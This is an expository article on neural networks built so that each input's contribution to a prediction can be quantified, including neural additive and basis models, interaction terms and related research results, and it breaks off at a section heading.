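# Neural networks designed so that each input's effect on a prediction can be quantified

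## What it means to quantify an input's effect on a prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs come close to known answers. In an ordinary, or dense, network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. All the inputs mix from the first layer on, so nobody can tell from the weights how much a given input added to a given output. A smaller family of networks avoids this by leaving out many of the connections. The simplest, the neural additive model, gives each input its own small network, called a subnetwork, and adds up the results. These designs are mostly for tabular data, which has rows and columns, with each column holding a named quantity such as age or income. Researchers design them with decisions in medicine, lending and criminal justice in mind, where people want reasons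 as well as predictions. The main alternative is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the network unrestricted and uses a separate method to describe its behaviour afterwards.

"Effect" has at least four meanings in this literature, and they give different numbers once a model is more complicated than a linear regression, so it is not obvious which number to calculate.

### The linear benchmark

A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds the products to a constant:

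prediction = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Raising x₁ by one unit always changes the prediction by b₁, whatever the other inputs are. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call coefficients like b₁ "the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect".

Even in a linear model, judging inputs by their coefficients alone can be misleading. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a formula that predicts a car's horsepower as 2.466 times its top speed in miles per hour, minus 13.13 times its length in metres, plus 0.063 times its engine displacement in cubic centimetres, minus 206.9. Length has by far the largest coefficient but the least effect on the predictions, because cars differ by only fractions of a metre in length and by thousands of cubic centimetres in displacement.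 Across the cars, the standard deviation of the length term is about 6 horsepower, compared with 68 for the top-speed term and 92 for the displacement term.

The useful quantity is therefore the coefficient times the input's value, and that product needs a baseline. In a second formula, for fuel use, each kilogram of weight adds 0.0000113 gallons per mile. For a 2,000 kg car, the product is 0.023 gallons per mile relative to a car that weighs nothing. Rousseeuw instead multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the value and its average. The average car weighs 1,562 kg, so relative to it, the 2,000 kg car's weight contributes about 0.005 gallons per mile. Calculated this way, the contributions of all the inputs add up exactly to the difference between the car's prediction and the average prediction.

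### Link functions and additive models

Many models predict a probability, which must be between 0 and 1, but a sum of contributions can be any number. The usual solution is to treat the sum as the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and convert it into a probability at the end. A fixed transformation between the sum and the predicted quantity is called a link function.

Rousseeuw illustrates the arithmetic with a regression on 1,000 German loan applications. His made-up applicant is a 55-year-old woman who wants to borrow 6,000 over 36 months for a used car. The purpose of the loan contributes +1.03, her age +0.42, the interest rate +0.24, her sex +0.14 and borrowing alone +0.03. The length of the loan contributes −0.47 and the amount −0.25. Allowing for rounding, the contributions sum to 1.13. Adding the average log-odds of 0.96 gives 2.09, which is a predicted 89% chance that the loan succeeds.

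A used car as the purpose adds 1.03 to every applicant's log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on what the applicant's probability would be without it. It raises this applicant's probability by 15 percentage points, from 74% to 89%. It would add 24 points for someone at 50% and less than one for someone at 99%. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that even a linear term has a non-linear effect once a link function follows it. A claim that a model shows exact contributions to a probability therefore applies only to the scale on which the model adds them.

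Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum and dropped the straight lines. Their model has the form

link(expected outcome) = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ)

where each s is a smooth curve that the procedure estimates from the data, with no formula chosen in advance. These curves are now called shape functions. Each one averages zero over the data, so its height at a person's value is that person's contribution relative to the average. The authors had a statistical motive: to estimate an unrestricted surface one averages the outcomes of similar cases, and with many inputs there are hardly any similar cases. But they also noted that the model "allows easier interpretations of the contributions of each variable".

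In their data on 157 heart-transplant patients, the shape function for age is roughly flat up to 45 and then climbs steeply. A quadratic formula fitted to the same data shows the risk falling before it rises. They thought this might be misleading, but they had too little data to decide between the two. For 306 breast-cancer patients, a sum of straight lines explained 7% of the deviance (the counterpart of variance when predicting probabilities), and a sum of curves explained 13%. A formula that other statisticians had built by hand explained 15%. It included the product of the patient's age and the year of the operation, which no sum of one-input curves can express.

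### What an interaction does to the question

A product like that is an interaction: a part of the output that depends on two or more inputs jointly and that nobody can split into separate functions of each. The part that depends on one input alone is that input's main effect. Take

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

Raising x₁ by 1 raises the prediction by 1 + x₂, so by 1 when x₂ = 0 and by 4 when x₂ = 3. No single coefficient for x₁, and no curve that depends on x₁ alone, gives the right effect in both cases.

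O'Neill, Angus and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Powerful and Interpretable Models with Regression Networks*, trained several models on artificial data generated from this formula. Linear regression had a mean squared error of 47.5, and a sum of one-input functions had an error of 37.9. A dense network had an error of 0.0055, as did a network that added a function of the pair of inputs to the one-input functions.

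The dense network thus computes f almost perfectly, but we still can't read the effect of x₁ from it as a number, for two reasons. First, x₁ and x₂ enter the units of the first layer together, so no group of weights belongs to x₁ alone. Restricting the connections fixes this. Second, the effect of x₁ depends on x₂ in the formula itself, and no architecture can change that. A restricted network can, however, keep the joint part visible as a separate term. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, with zero as the baseline for both, f is 11, of which 2 comes from x₁ alone, 3 from x₂ alone, and 6 from the pair.

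One can still divide the 6 between the inputs. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes a case in which two inputs would raise a prediction by 9% if their average effects were summed, but together raise it by 11%. It suggests crediting 6.5% to one and 4.5% to the other. Such a division gives each input a single score, but *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) argues that one score cannot show whether an input acts on its own or only in combination with others, and that the other inputs may cancel or reverse its effect. In f, raising x₁ has no effect on the output when x₂ = −1 and lowers it when x₂ < −1.

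### Four things called an effect

The slope at a point is the rate at which the prediction changes for a very small change in one input. Calculus gives it exactly for any network built from smooth units, including dense networks, so it doesn't require a restricted design. Using the slope to estimate the effect of a larger change can give the wrong answer. For the function x², the slope at 1 is 2, but going from 1 to 2 adds 3. In one example that Scholbeck and colleagues plot, the error from using the slope this way is almost as large as the true change in the prediction. They recommend subtracting the prediction before the change from the prediction after it, which works for any model.

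An input's contribution in a case is its share of one prediction, relative to a baseline. Whether the model alone determines that share depends on its architecture. In an additive model whose functions take one input each, the contribution is the value of the input's shape function in that case. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) argues that once a model contains functions of pairs of inputs, an input's contribution is neither explicit nor unique, because the model does not determine how to divide the shared terms between inputs.

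The curve over all cases shows how the prediction varies over an input's whole range. In a one-input additive model, the shape function is this curve and holds for every case. For a dense network, one has to construct the curve by setting the input to a given value in every row of the data, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for other values. Averaging can hide effects that differ between cases. In f, increasing x₁ by 1 lowers the prediction by 2 when x₂ = −3 and raises it by 2 when x₂ = 1, so if a data set had equal numbers of both cases, the averaged curve would show no effect of x₁.

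A curve that correctly shows an input's effect on every prediction a model makes may still describe the real relationship badly. *Interpretability-by-Design* gives an example in which bicycle rentals drop between 8 and 10 in the morning on working days, when the commute ends, and rise on days off. An additive model with one function per input has a single curve for the hour, so it must give the hour the same effect on both kinds of day. Adding functions of pairs of inputs lets the model distinguish between them, but the effect then varies from row to row. On working days, the predicted drop ranges from 257 to 430 rentals, excluding the most extreme tenth of the rows.

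The remaining sense is the result of changing the input in the world. *FADO* (2026) writes it as

E[Y | do(Xᵢ = b)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = a)]

Here Y is the actual outcome, E is its average, and "do" means that someone sets the input to a value rather than just observing it. *CAS* (2026) distinguishes what contributed to a prediction from how to allocate the effect of an intervention. Rousseeuw's example of a loan applicant shows how much the two can differ. He based it on a real case in the data, a young man whose predicted chance of success was 48%. In the example, the young man learns how the model works, gives a used car as the loan's purpose, shortens the loan and has his mother fill in the form. The prediction rises to 89%. Every contribution to the new figure is exact, but none of the changes, except perhaps the shorter loan, would make repayment more likely.

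A network's structure can give an input's exact contribution to a single prediction and the exact curve of its contributions across all cases. Both are measured on the scale on which the model adds, and both need qualification if inputs interact. The structure isn't essential for calculating the slope of the prediction with respect to an input. It can't show what would happen if the input were changed in the world, because that depends on causal relationships outside the model.

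### Two statements of the aim

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the interpretability of regression to how easily a practitioner can determine the numerical effect of a particular input on a particular prediction. They want a neural network with the same property. In the terms above, this effect is the input's contribution in a case, but it must also be easy to determine, so an amount that took a specialist a week to work out would not qualify.

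In *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018) use a looser definition, under which a network is explainable if its structure makes it relatively easy to describe the features and transformations it has learned. The learned features in their network are weighted sums of the inputs. The network passes each sum through its own curve and adds the results.

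A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Because x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², a network of the kind that Vaughan and colleagues propose can reproduce f with a few easily drawn curves. These curves describe the model completely, but several of them combine x₁ with x₂, so they do not give a practitioner a separate amount for x₁. O'Neill and colleagues solve this problem only in part, because their function for the pair does not divide the joint amount between the two inputs.

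Both groups also want good predictions. O'Neill and colleagues describe the ideal as the interpretability of regression with the predictive power of a dense network. Vaughan and colleagues warn that explainability is not enough by itself, since a linear model, for example, is very explainable but likely to approximate a complex surface poorly. They also caution that a network may be easy to describe and still not match the process that produced the data, and that in practice the user will never know how close the match is.

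### Start flexible, then restrict

One way to build a model that is both readable and accurate is to start with a linear regression and make it more flexible, as Hastie and Tibshirani did. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) recommends the opposite order: start with an architecture flexible enough to approximate almost any function, then restrict it until people can interpret it. Sudjianto and Zhang both worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, where a model has to agree with business knowledge (a worse credit score should mean a higher predicted risk of default) and someone has to be able to check that it does. The starting point may matter less than it seems, because the restrictions may remove the flexibility that made the architecture attractive. A dense network can approximate almost any function as closely as one likes, but it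 loses this ability when restricted to one subnetwork per input.

Sudjianto and Zhang list several restrictions, beginning with additivity, which means that the output is a sum of separate parts. Sparsity means that there are few inputs and few parts. Linearity means that effects are straight lines, and smoothness means that they have no jumps or kinks. Monotonicity means that an effect only rises or only falls where experts know the direction. Sudjianto and Zhang also ask whether a person can plot the effects.

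The other two entries are complications that a designer may have reason to accept but should keep small. A projection is a weighted sum that merges several inputs into one, like the learned features of Vaughan and colleagues. It is easier to interpret when it draws on few inputs and overlaps little with other projections. Segmentation divides the data into groups and gives each group its own formula, and fewer groups are better. It can make a model simple to interpret for each person's prediction but hard to grasp as a whole. Some dense networks, for example, amount to many linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the data. Sudjianto and Zhang give a pruned network of this type the highest mark for linearity when judging a single case and the lowest when judging the entire model.

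Ratings run from one star, for a model that cannot satisfy a restriction, to four, for a model that satisfies it automatically. Overall, linear models with a link function get four stars and additive models get three and a half. Decision trees get four for single cases and two and a half for the model as a whole. A network that Zhang and Sudjianto helped to develop, which adds functions of single inputs and of pairs, gets the same three and a half as the classical additive model, although the pairs bring back the problem of shared contributions. Sudjianto and Zhang call their template qualitative and state that interpretability has no common quantitative measure. The stars are therefore the judgement of two researchers who were partly rating their own designs, and half a star does not correspond to any measured quantity.

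## One subnetwork for each input, with the outputs added

The strictest restriction on a network is to keep each input separate until the final sum. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its usual name, shortened to NAM. A NAM keeps Hastie and Tibshirani's additive formula and computes each shape function with its own subnetwork. The constant in the sum is called the bias, a technical term unrelated to unfairness.

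### The curves are the model

A subnetwork with one input and one output computes a function that can be plotted as a curve, however many weights it has. The plot can replace the subnetwork, because it shows the output for every value that the input takes. To reproduce any prediction, one can read the height of each curve at its input's value and add these heights to the bias. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the plots "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction".

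The best argument for a NAM is that it needs no second model to explain it, so it avoids the errors such a model can introduce. LIME, a post-hoc method, fits a simple model to a dense network's behaviour around a single case. Agarwal and colleagues object that such explanations often misrepresent what the network computes and give no view of the model as a whole.

The plots also reveal unexpected patterns. Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM to predict deaths in intensive care from 17 pieces of information about each patient, including the PF ratio, which measures how well oxygen passes from the air into the blood. The curve for this ratio showed a sudden drop in risk at 332. The drop appeared because most patients had never had their ratio measured, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the average, 332. Doctors often skip a measurement when a patient seems well in that respect, so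 these patients really were at lower risk. But the model would probably underestimate the risk of a patient whose measured ratio was 332.

Because a NAM processes each input separately, it is also easy to edit. In a NAM trained on data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, the curve for race gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk of reoffending than white or Asian defendants. Agarwal and colleagues point out that one can set this curve to zero without changing the rest of the model. They advise against leaving race out before training, because the model would then attribute some of its effect to inputs correlated with race.

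### Training the subnetworks together

In the 1990s, before deep learning, statisticians built generalized additive neural networks, which had a separate subnetwork for each input. According to Agarwal and colleagues, these started with a single hidden unit per input. A person then looked at plots of what the model had failed to explain, added or removed units, and retrained the network. This was so laborious that the subnetworks typically had only one to five hidden units, and nobody could automate the process.

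A NAM's subnetworks are much larger. The standard version has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and all the subnetworks train at once. At each step, the model makes predictions for a batch of up to 1,024 rows and compares them with the known answers. Backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, then calculates how each weight affected the error. Because the outputs are added, every subnetwork receives the same error signal for a given row and uses it to adjust its own weights. The subnetworks share no connections, but what one learns depends on how much of the outcome the others account for.

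Training minimizes the prediction error plus two penalties, one on large weights and one on large subnetwork outputs. The output penalty keeps an input's contribution near zero unless the data support a larger one. Training can also switch off whole subnetworks at random, which encourages the model to spread an effect across correlated inputs when any one of them could account for it.

The heights of the curves are still partly arbitrary. Adding 3 to every value of one curve and subtracting 3 from every value of another changes both inputs' contributions but no prediction. Agarwal and colleagues remove this freedom by shifting each curve until it averages zero over the training data, as Hastie and Tibshirani's curves do, and adjusting the bias to compensate. Deleting a curve then leaves the average sum unchanged. They say that this centring makes the shape functions identifiable. It fixes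 the curves' heights, but when inputs are correlated, part of one input's effect can still be attributed to another.

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different curves. Agarwal and colleagues plot the curves from up to 100 NAMs on top of one another, with shading to show how many cases lie in each part of the range. Where the curves diverge, usually because there are few cases, no single curve is a reliable estimate of the input's effect. Combining the models also makes the predictions slightly more accurate. Averaging their sums before applying the link function gives another additive model, whose curves are the averages of the individual curves.

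### The same contribution at two levels of risk

As in Rousseeuw's loan example, the curves for a yes-or-no outcome add up to log-odds. Suppose a NAM for predicting death has a bias of −2.0, and a patient's three inputs contribute +0.9, +0.6 and −0.3. The sum is −0.8, which corresponds to a 31% probability of death. Without the first input's contribution, the sum would be −1.7, or 15%, so that input raises the patient's predicted risk by about 16 percentage points.

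For a second patient, the other terms sum to −5.0. Adding the same +0.9 brings the total to −4.1 and raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.6%, an increase of about one percentage point.

In both cases the +0.9 multiplies the odds (the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving) by e^0.9, or about 2.5. The contribution is constant only in this sense. A doctor weighing a treatment with serious side effects would want to know whether the input raises the probability of dying by 16 percentage points or by one, and can't tell from the input's curve without the rest of the patient's sum.

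### Sharp jumps

Real data contain jumps. In the intensive-care model, risk falls slightly just above blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively beyond those levels. Ordinary neural networks tend to smooth over such jumps, while curves built from decision trees can pick them up easily because a tree splits the data at thresholds.

The output of the usual hidden unit, the ReLU, is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A steep jump requires a very large weight, which training has to reach in small steps. The output also keeps rising after the jump, so other units have to cancel the further rise.

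Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data. They placed 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no labels at each point. Neighbouring points had unrelated probabilities, so the correct curve was jagged everywhere. A network with 1,024 ReLU units still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes over the data. The network was large enough to fit the jumps, but training on small batches kept it from doing so. The problem disappeared when each training step used the whole data set.

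Their remedy is the exp-centred unit, or ExU:

h(x) = f(e^w(x − b))

Here b sets where the unit switches on and e^w sets how steeply it rises. A weight of 3 gives a slope of about 20 and a weight of 4 a slope of about 55, so small changes in w change the steepness a lot. The function f is a ReLU that stops rising at 1. With w = 3, the unit's output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 0.05 and is flat on either side, so it adds a narrow step without changing the slope of the rest of the curve. ExU units with standard starting weights also fit jagged curves poorly, so Agarwal and colleagues start the weights at around 3 to 4, which makes the curve jagged from the start. On the artificial data, a network of ExU units fit the jumps much more closely than the ReLU network had.

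A subnetwork with a thousand narrow steps can fit noise as easily as real jumps, so it needs strong regularization, which discourages a model from fitting noise. The main method is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training. Each reduced subnetwork gives a jagged curve, and the full subnetwork behaves like a smoother average of these curves. For a NAM that detects credit-card fraud, the best setting switched off 80% of the hidden units at a time.

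The evidence that ExU units help is mixed. On the fraud data, they raised the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases (1 is perfect), from about 0.974 to 0.980. For predicting house prices, credit scores and reoffending, the authors themselves chose ordinary units after tuning. On the intensive-care data, both kinds scored about 0.829, but the ExU curves were jumpier. Two NAMs can therefore predict equally well while their curves show the risk changing at different points, even though each set of curves describes its own model exactly.

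### Several outcomes from the same subnetworks

Additive models don't require neural networks. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds its curves from a very large number of shallow decision trees and is about as accurate as a NAM. Agarwal and colleagues prefer networks partly because they are easier to combine with other models and to extend to new tasks.

Their main example is a NAM that predicts several outcomes at once. Each input has several subnetworks, and each outcome uses its own weighted sum of them. The reader still sees one curve for each pair of input and outcome. They tested this on six artificial tasks that shared two of their three shape functions and differed in the third. With 2,500 training examples, the joint model's mean squared error was 34% lower than that of separate NAMs. The joint model did better in 119 of 120 comparisons.

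The gain on real data was much smaller. Treating men and women in the Florida data as two separate tasks raised the overall AUC from 0.737 to 0.739, well within the variation between test runs. But the curves changed, and showed that the charge degree mattered almost twice as much for women as for men. This difference was not visible in the single model's curves because 81% of the defendants were men.

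### Building all the curves from shared functions

A separate subnetwork for each input becomes expensive when there are thousands of inputs. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, replace the subnetworks with a single network that takes one number and returns 100. Each of the 100 outputs is a basis function, a curve that all the inputs share. The curve fᵢ for input i is a weighted sum of these:

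fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ,₁₀₀h₁₀₀(xᵢ)

For example, if h₁ were a rising line and h₂ a hump, the curve for age might be twice the line plus half the hump, and the curve for income might be three times the hump minus the line. The shared network processes each input separately, so age's contribution still depends on age alone.

The shared network has about 63,000 parameters, and each input needs only about 100 more. A standard NAM needs about 6,400 for every input, so the two designs are the same size at ten inputs and diverge after that. Radenovic and colleagues measured both size and speed:

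| Data set | Inputs | NAM parameters | Neural basis model parameters | NAM rows per second | Neural basis model rows per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 54,000 | 65,000 | 500,000 | 3.4 million |
| Forest cover types | 54 | 363,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 | 530,000 |
| Newsgroup articles | 146,016 | 984 million | 18 million | 23 | 9,000 |

The speed on the newsgroup articles depends on a shortcut for data in which almost every value is absent. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found that both designs slow down beyond about 1,000 inputs when the data has no such gaps. The researchers therefore fixed the number of curves in advance, at 50 for example, and let the model choose which inputs to use. Each curve starts with a weighted mixture of all the inputs, and training gradually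 shifts the weight onto a single input. A NAM with 50 curves then ran at good speed with up to 50,000 inputs. The reader also has only 50 plots to examine instead of thousands.

Sharing the basis functions also makes the curves more stable. Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on the California house prices and measured how much the curves varied between runs. The average standard deviation was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for neural basis models, with most of the difference where data were scarce. This helps anyone who wants the same explanation after retraining. But sharing also limits which curves the model can represent, so the stable curves aren't necessarily closer to the truth. All 100 models may agree in a region with hardly any data because the shared functions impose a shape learned from data elsewhere.

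Neural basis models predicted slightly better than NAMs in all 14 comparisons that Radenovic and colleagues report. EBMs did marginally better than neural basis models on two of the three data sets where the researchers ran both, although they describe their model as the best of the additive models.

NODE-GAM, which Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg published in 2022, builds its curves from decision trees with soft splits, so that the trees can be trained like neural networks. In figures that Radenovic and colleagues collected for eight data sets, NODE-GAM without functions of pairs did better than NAMs on five and worse on three. Neural basis models beat it on seven of the eight. Most of the gaps are tiny. On one data set of particle collisions, for example, the three models' error rates are 29.69%, 29.70% and 29.72%. So the choice between these designs depends more on speed and stability than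 on accuracy.

### Error bands around the curves

An ensemble of NAMs shows where the curves disagree, but the spread of the curves isn't a confidence interval. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) derives error bands from a single trained model. It uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the peak of a bell-shaped distribution over possible weights. The more a small change in the weights would worsen the fit, the more precisely the data determine them and the narrower the distribution. The method then approximates each curve as a linear function of its weights near the peak, which converts uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the curve's height at each value of the input.

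The same calculation estimates how much the data support each subnetwork, so the model can drop unneeded inputs. To keep the calculation manageable, the method treats the weights of different subnetworks as independent. The resulting bands therefore can't show that one curve might be higher if another were lower, which can happen when inputs are correlated.

*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. It applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer of each model in an ensemble and adds the variation between the models. The last-layer calculation treats the earlier layers as fixed, which leaves out uncertainty about them, and the variation between models restores some of it. The resulting intervals are pointwise, so a 95% interval is meant to cover the curve's height at one value of the input, not the whole curve at once. The method computes the intervals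 on the scale on which the outputs are added, then converts the endpoints if the reader wants another scale.

### Curves from a pretrained model

All these methods train a new model for every data set. In *GAMformer*, Mueller, Siems and colleagues (2024) instead trained a single model once, on artificial tables, to produce shape functions for new data sets. GAMformer is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with about 51 million parameters. Given a new table with known outcomes, it returns all the shape functions in a single pass without changing its weights, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

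GAMformer divides each input's range into 64 bins and estimates one height per bin. To make a prediction, it looks up the height of the bin each input falls into and adds the heights. Mueller and colleagues chose bins over subnetworks because bins can represent sudden jumps without anything like ExU units.

The transformer mixes the inputs while it estimates the curves, so the curve for age depends on the whole table. Once the curves are estimated, age's contribution to a prediction depends only on age. The predictions are therefore as readable as those of a NAM, but the procedure that chose the curves is a large dense computation that nobody can read. NAM training isn't very transparent either, although it at least minimizes a stated error on the data set in question. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) takes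 another approach to making pretrained models for tables readable. Its model shows how much weight each training case has in a prediction, but gives no separate amount for each input.

Mueller and colleagues compared GAMformer with EBMs on artificial data in which the outcome was 1 if x₃ was greater than x₁, and x₂ was irrelevant. Both models found the right directions for the effects of x₁ and x₃ and ranked every test case correctly. But overlaying the curves for x₁ and x₃ requires a scale of ±20 log-odds for GAMformer and only ±10 for the EBM. Doubling all the contributions leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking can't show which amounts are right.

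They also varied the size of the problem. With 512 rows and 64 inputs, GAMformer had an AUC of 0.95, against 0.89 for the EBM. They concluded that GAMformer consistently matches or outperforms EBMs, but with only 32 rows and 64 inputs it scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the EBM scored 0.63. On real classification data, they report accuracy comparable to that of other additive models. GAMformer has trouble with more than the 100 inputs used in pretraining, and the time needed to estimate the curves grows with the square of the number of rows and of inputs.

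### Adding up evidence in images

BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, add up evidence from small patches of an image rather than using one curve per pixel, because a single pixel carries almost no information about what a picture shows. A network scores how strongly each patch, at most 33 pixels wide, suggests each possible label, without access to the rest of the image. The model averages the scores over all the patches and converts the averages into probabilities. A map can then show exactly how much each patch contributed to a label.

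The map is exact in the same way as a NAM's curves, but it is less informative because it shows where the evidence is without showing what about each patch counted as evidence. A NAM's curve shows how the contribution changes over an input's whole range. The contribution of a patch of 33 by 33 pixels can't be plotted this way, because it depends on how more than 1,000 pixels combine inside the network.

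In 2022, Radenovic and colleagues used named attributes instead of patches. For photographs of birds, an ordinary image network and a set of linear classifiers first score 278 attributes, such as orange legs or striped wings. A neural basis model then gives each attribute its own curve and adds the results. On a data set of 200 bird species, it identified 76.8% of the birds correctly, the same as a dense network that used the same attributes. On a larger set of 1,486 species, it identified 42.3% correctly, compared with 45.8% for the dense network. The model gives the exact contribution of the orange-legs score to a prediction, but its curves don't show whether the image network and classifiers scored that attribute correctly.

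## Adding the effects of pairs of inputs

A NAM gives each input one curve that applies in every case, so it can't represent an input whose effect depends on another input. Many researchers consider this too strict, so they add functions of two inputs to the sum. A reader can still plot each of these functions as a surface or a heatmap. However, there are many more pairs than inputs, and a function of two inputs can also represent any effect that a curve can. A designer therefore has to decide which pairs to allow and how to keep them from representing effects that the curves should show.

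### What a sum of curves must miss

For the formula f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, a little algebra gives the exact loss. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ vary independently, with averages m₁ and m₂. Write each input as its average plus a deviation, so that x₁ = m₁ + d₁ and x₂ = m₂ + d₂. Multiplying out gives

f = constant + (1 + m₂)d₁ + (1 + m₁)d₂ + d₁d₂

Two curves, which here are straight lines, can represent the terms in d₁ and d₂, but they can't represent any of the product d₁d₂, which is (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂). At any fixed value of x₁, d₂ averages zero, so the product does too, and a curve for x₁ can't capture any of it. The same is true for x₂. The mean squared error of the best additive model is therefore the variance of the product. When the inputs are independent, this is the variance of x₁ times the variance of x₂.

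O'Neill and colleagues describe artificial data in which x₁ has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and x₂ has an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 3.5. The lowest possible error for a sum of curves is then 2² × 3.5² = 49, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the subnetworks. The variance of f is 134, so the best additive model explains 63% of it.

The best curves for this formula are straight lines, so linear regression should do as well as a NAM. Its reported error of 47.5 is close to the theoretical minimum of 49, and a limited validation sample could easily account for the difference. The 37.9 that O'Neill and colleagues report for single-input subnetworks is harder to explain, because it is well below the minimum. It is an average over several runs, with a standard deviation of 19. Four runs at 47.4 and one at zero would give this average and spread, but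 no additive model can reach zero on such data, so one run may have gone wrong. O'Neill and colleagues say in a footnote that a bug gave some of the artificial data sets the wrong averages or standard deviations, but they don't think it significantly affected the results. The model with a function of the pair had an error of 0.0055, which is so much lower that these problems don't change the overall comparison.

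Single-input models can have a similar minimum error on real data. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, predicted hourly bicycle rentals with three such models, built from soft trees, ordinary trees and splines. Their typical errors (root mean squared) were 100.7, 100.0 and 99.8 rentals, respectively. Such different methods would be unlikely to agree so closely unless the restriction to single-input effects limited their accuracy. Adding pairs reduced the errors of the two tree-based models to about 50. An unrestricted network of soft trees had an error of 36.

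Adding the pairs also changed the curves for single inputs. All three single-input models showed rentals rising as the temperature fell below about 11°C. The soft-tree model with pairs had no such rise in its temperature curve, which Chang and colleagues find more plausible, since cold weather is unlikely to make people cycle more. Leaving out a joint effect can therefore distort the contributions of single inputs as well as the predictions.

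### Training one level at a time

O'Neill and colleagues call their design a Regression Network. Its output is a sum of three kinds of function:

f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + … + r(x₁, …, xₙ)

The training procedure first trains the single-input subnetworks and freezes their weights. It then trains a subnetwork for every pair of inputs to predict the error left by the single-input subnetworks, and freezes those weights too. Finally, it trains r, the residual network, to predict the remaining error. This is an ordinary dense network that receives all the inputs. With r included, the model can in theory represent anything a dense network can.

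The order of training matters because f₁₂ receives x₁ and so can do anything that f₁ can. If all the parts trained together, the network could set f₁ and f₂ to zero and let f₁₂ compute all of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, or leave everything to r. The predictions would be the same, so minimizing the training error wouldn't favor the readable version. O'Neill and colleagues therefore add the principle that lower-level functions should explain as much as possible. They enforce it by training the curves to account for all they can, then freezing them before the pairs start to train. When they tried training everything at once, they found that the model might not learn the lower-level functions.

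Freezing can produce surprising curves. In the artificial data, x₂ averages −4, so the best line for x₁ has a slope of 1 + m₂ = −3, even though x₁ has a coefficient of +1 in the formula. This slope makes sense because it is the average effect of raising x₁ by 1 in these data, and once the pair function includes the missing product, the parts add up to f exactly. O'Neill and colleagues, however, warn that the first stage may learn "nonsensical functions" when a product dominates the outcome like this, and they suggest training all the levels together in such cases.

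The residual network is less readable than the rest of the model because it is dense, so its output can't be attributed to particular inputs or pairs. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, also object that it overfits as easily as any other dense network. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, it wasn't worth the loss of readability. It reduced the error on f from 0.0055 to 0.0036, but raised it from 0.0043 to 0.0072 on a more complicated formula and made predictions worse on five of six real data sets. O'Neill and colleagues had not expected this, and they think careful tuning might still make the residual network useful in some cases.

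A function of two inputs can be easier to understand than the single-input curves it supplements. In a model of California house prices, a curve for latitude can only raise or lower the predicted price across a whole east-west band of the state, and a curve for longitude can only do so along a north-south band. O'Neill and colleagues' surface for latitude and longitude together shows San Francisco and Los Angeles as distinct locations.

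### How quickly the parts multiply

A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triples. With 20 inputs, that is 190 pairs and 1,140 triples; with 100 inputs, it is 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Categorical inputs raise these counts further, because a category with 50 possible values usually becomes 50 yes-or-no inputs. O'Neill and colleagues had to abandon this encoding for two of their data sets.

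All these subnetworks take a lot of computation. Kishimoto and colleagues calculate that a NAM with 500 inputs and every pair would have about 850 million parameters. A neural basis model would have only 25 million, because its pairs share basis functions, but running the shared network for every pair would take 9.7 billion multiplications per row. On a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, neither design could run with more than about 100 inputs.

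Adding pairs also gives the reader many more plots to consult. In a model with 20 inputs and all 190 pairs, each input has one curve and appears in 19 surfaces, so someone who wants to know how age affects a prediction has to consult 20 plots. Sudjianto and Zhang consider functions of three or more inputs hard to interpret, "as we live in a 3D world". A surface uses two dimensions for the inputs and the third for the contribution, which leaves none for another input. Enouen and Liu drew maps of three regions at two levels of population to show the joint effect of latitude, longitude and population on Californian house prices. These maps show only a sample of the function, whereas a NAM's plots show the whole model.

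### GAMI-Net's three restrictions

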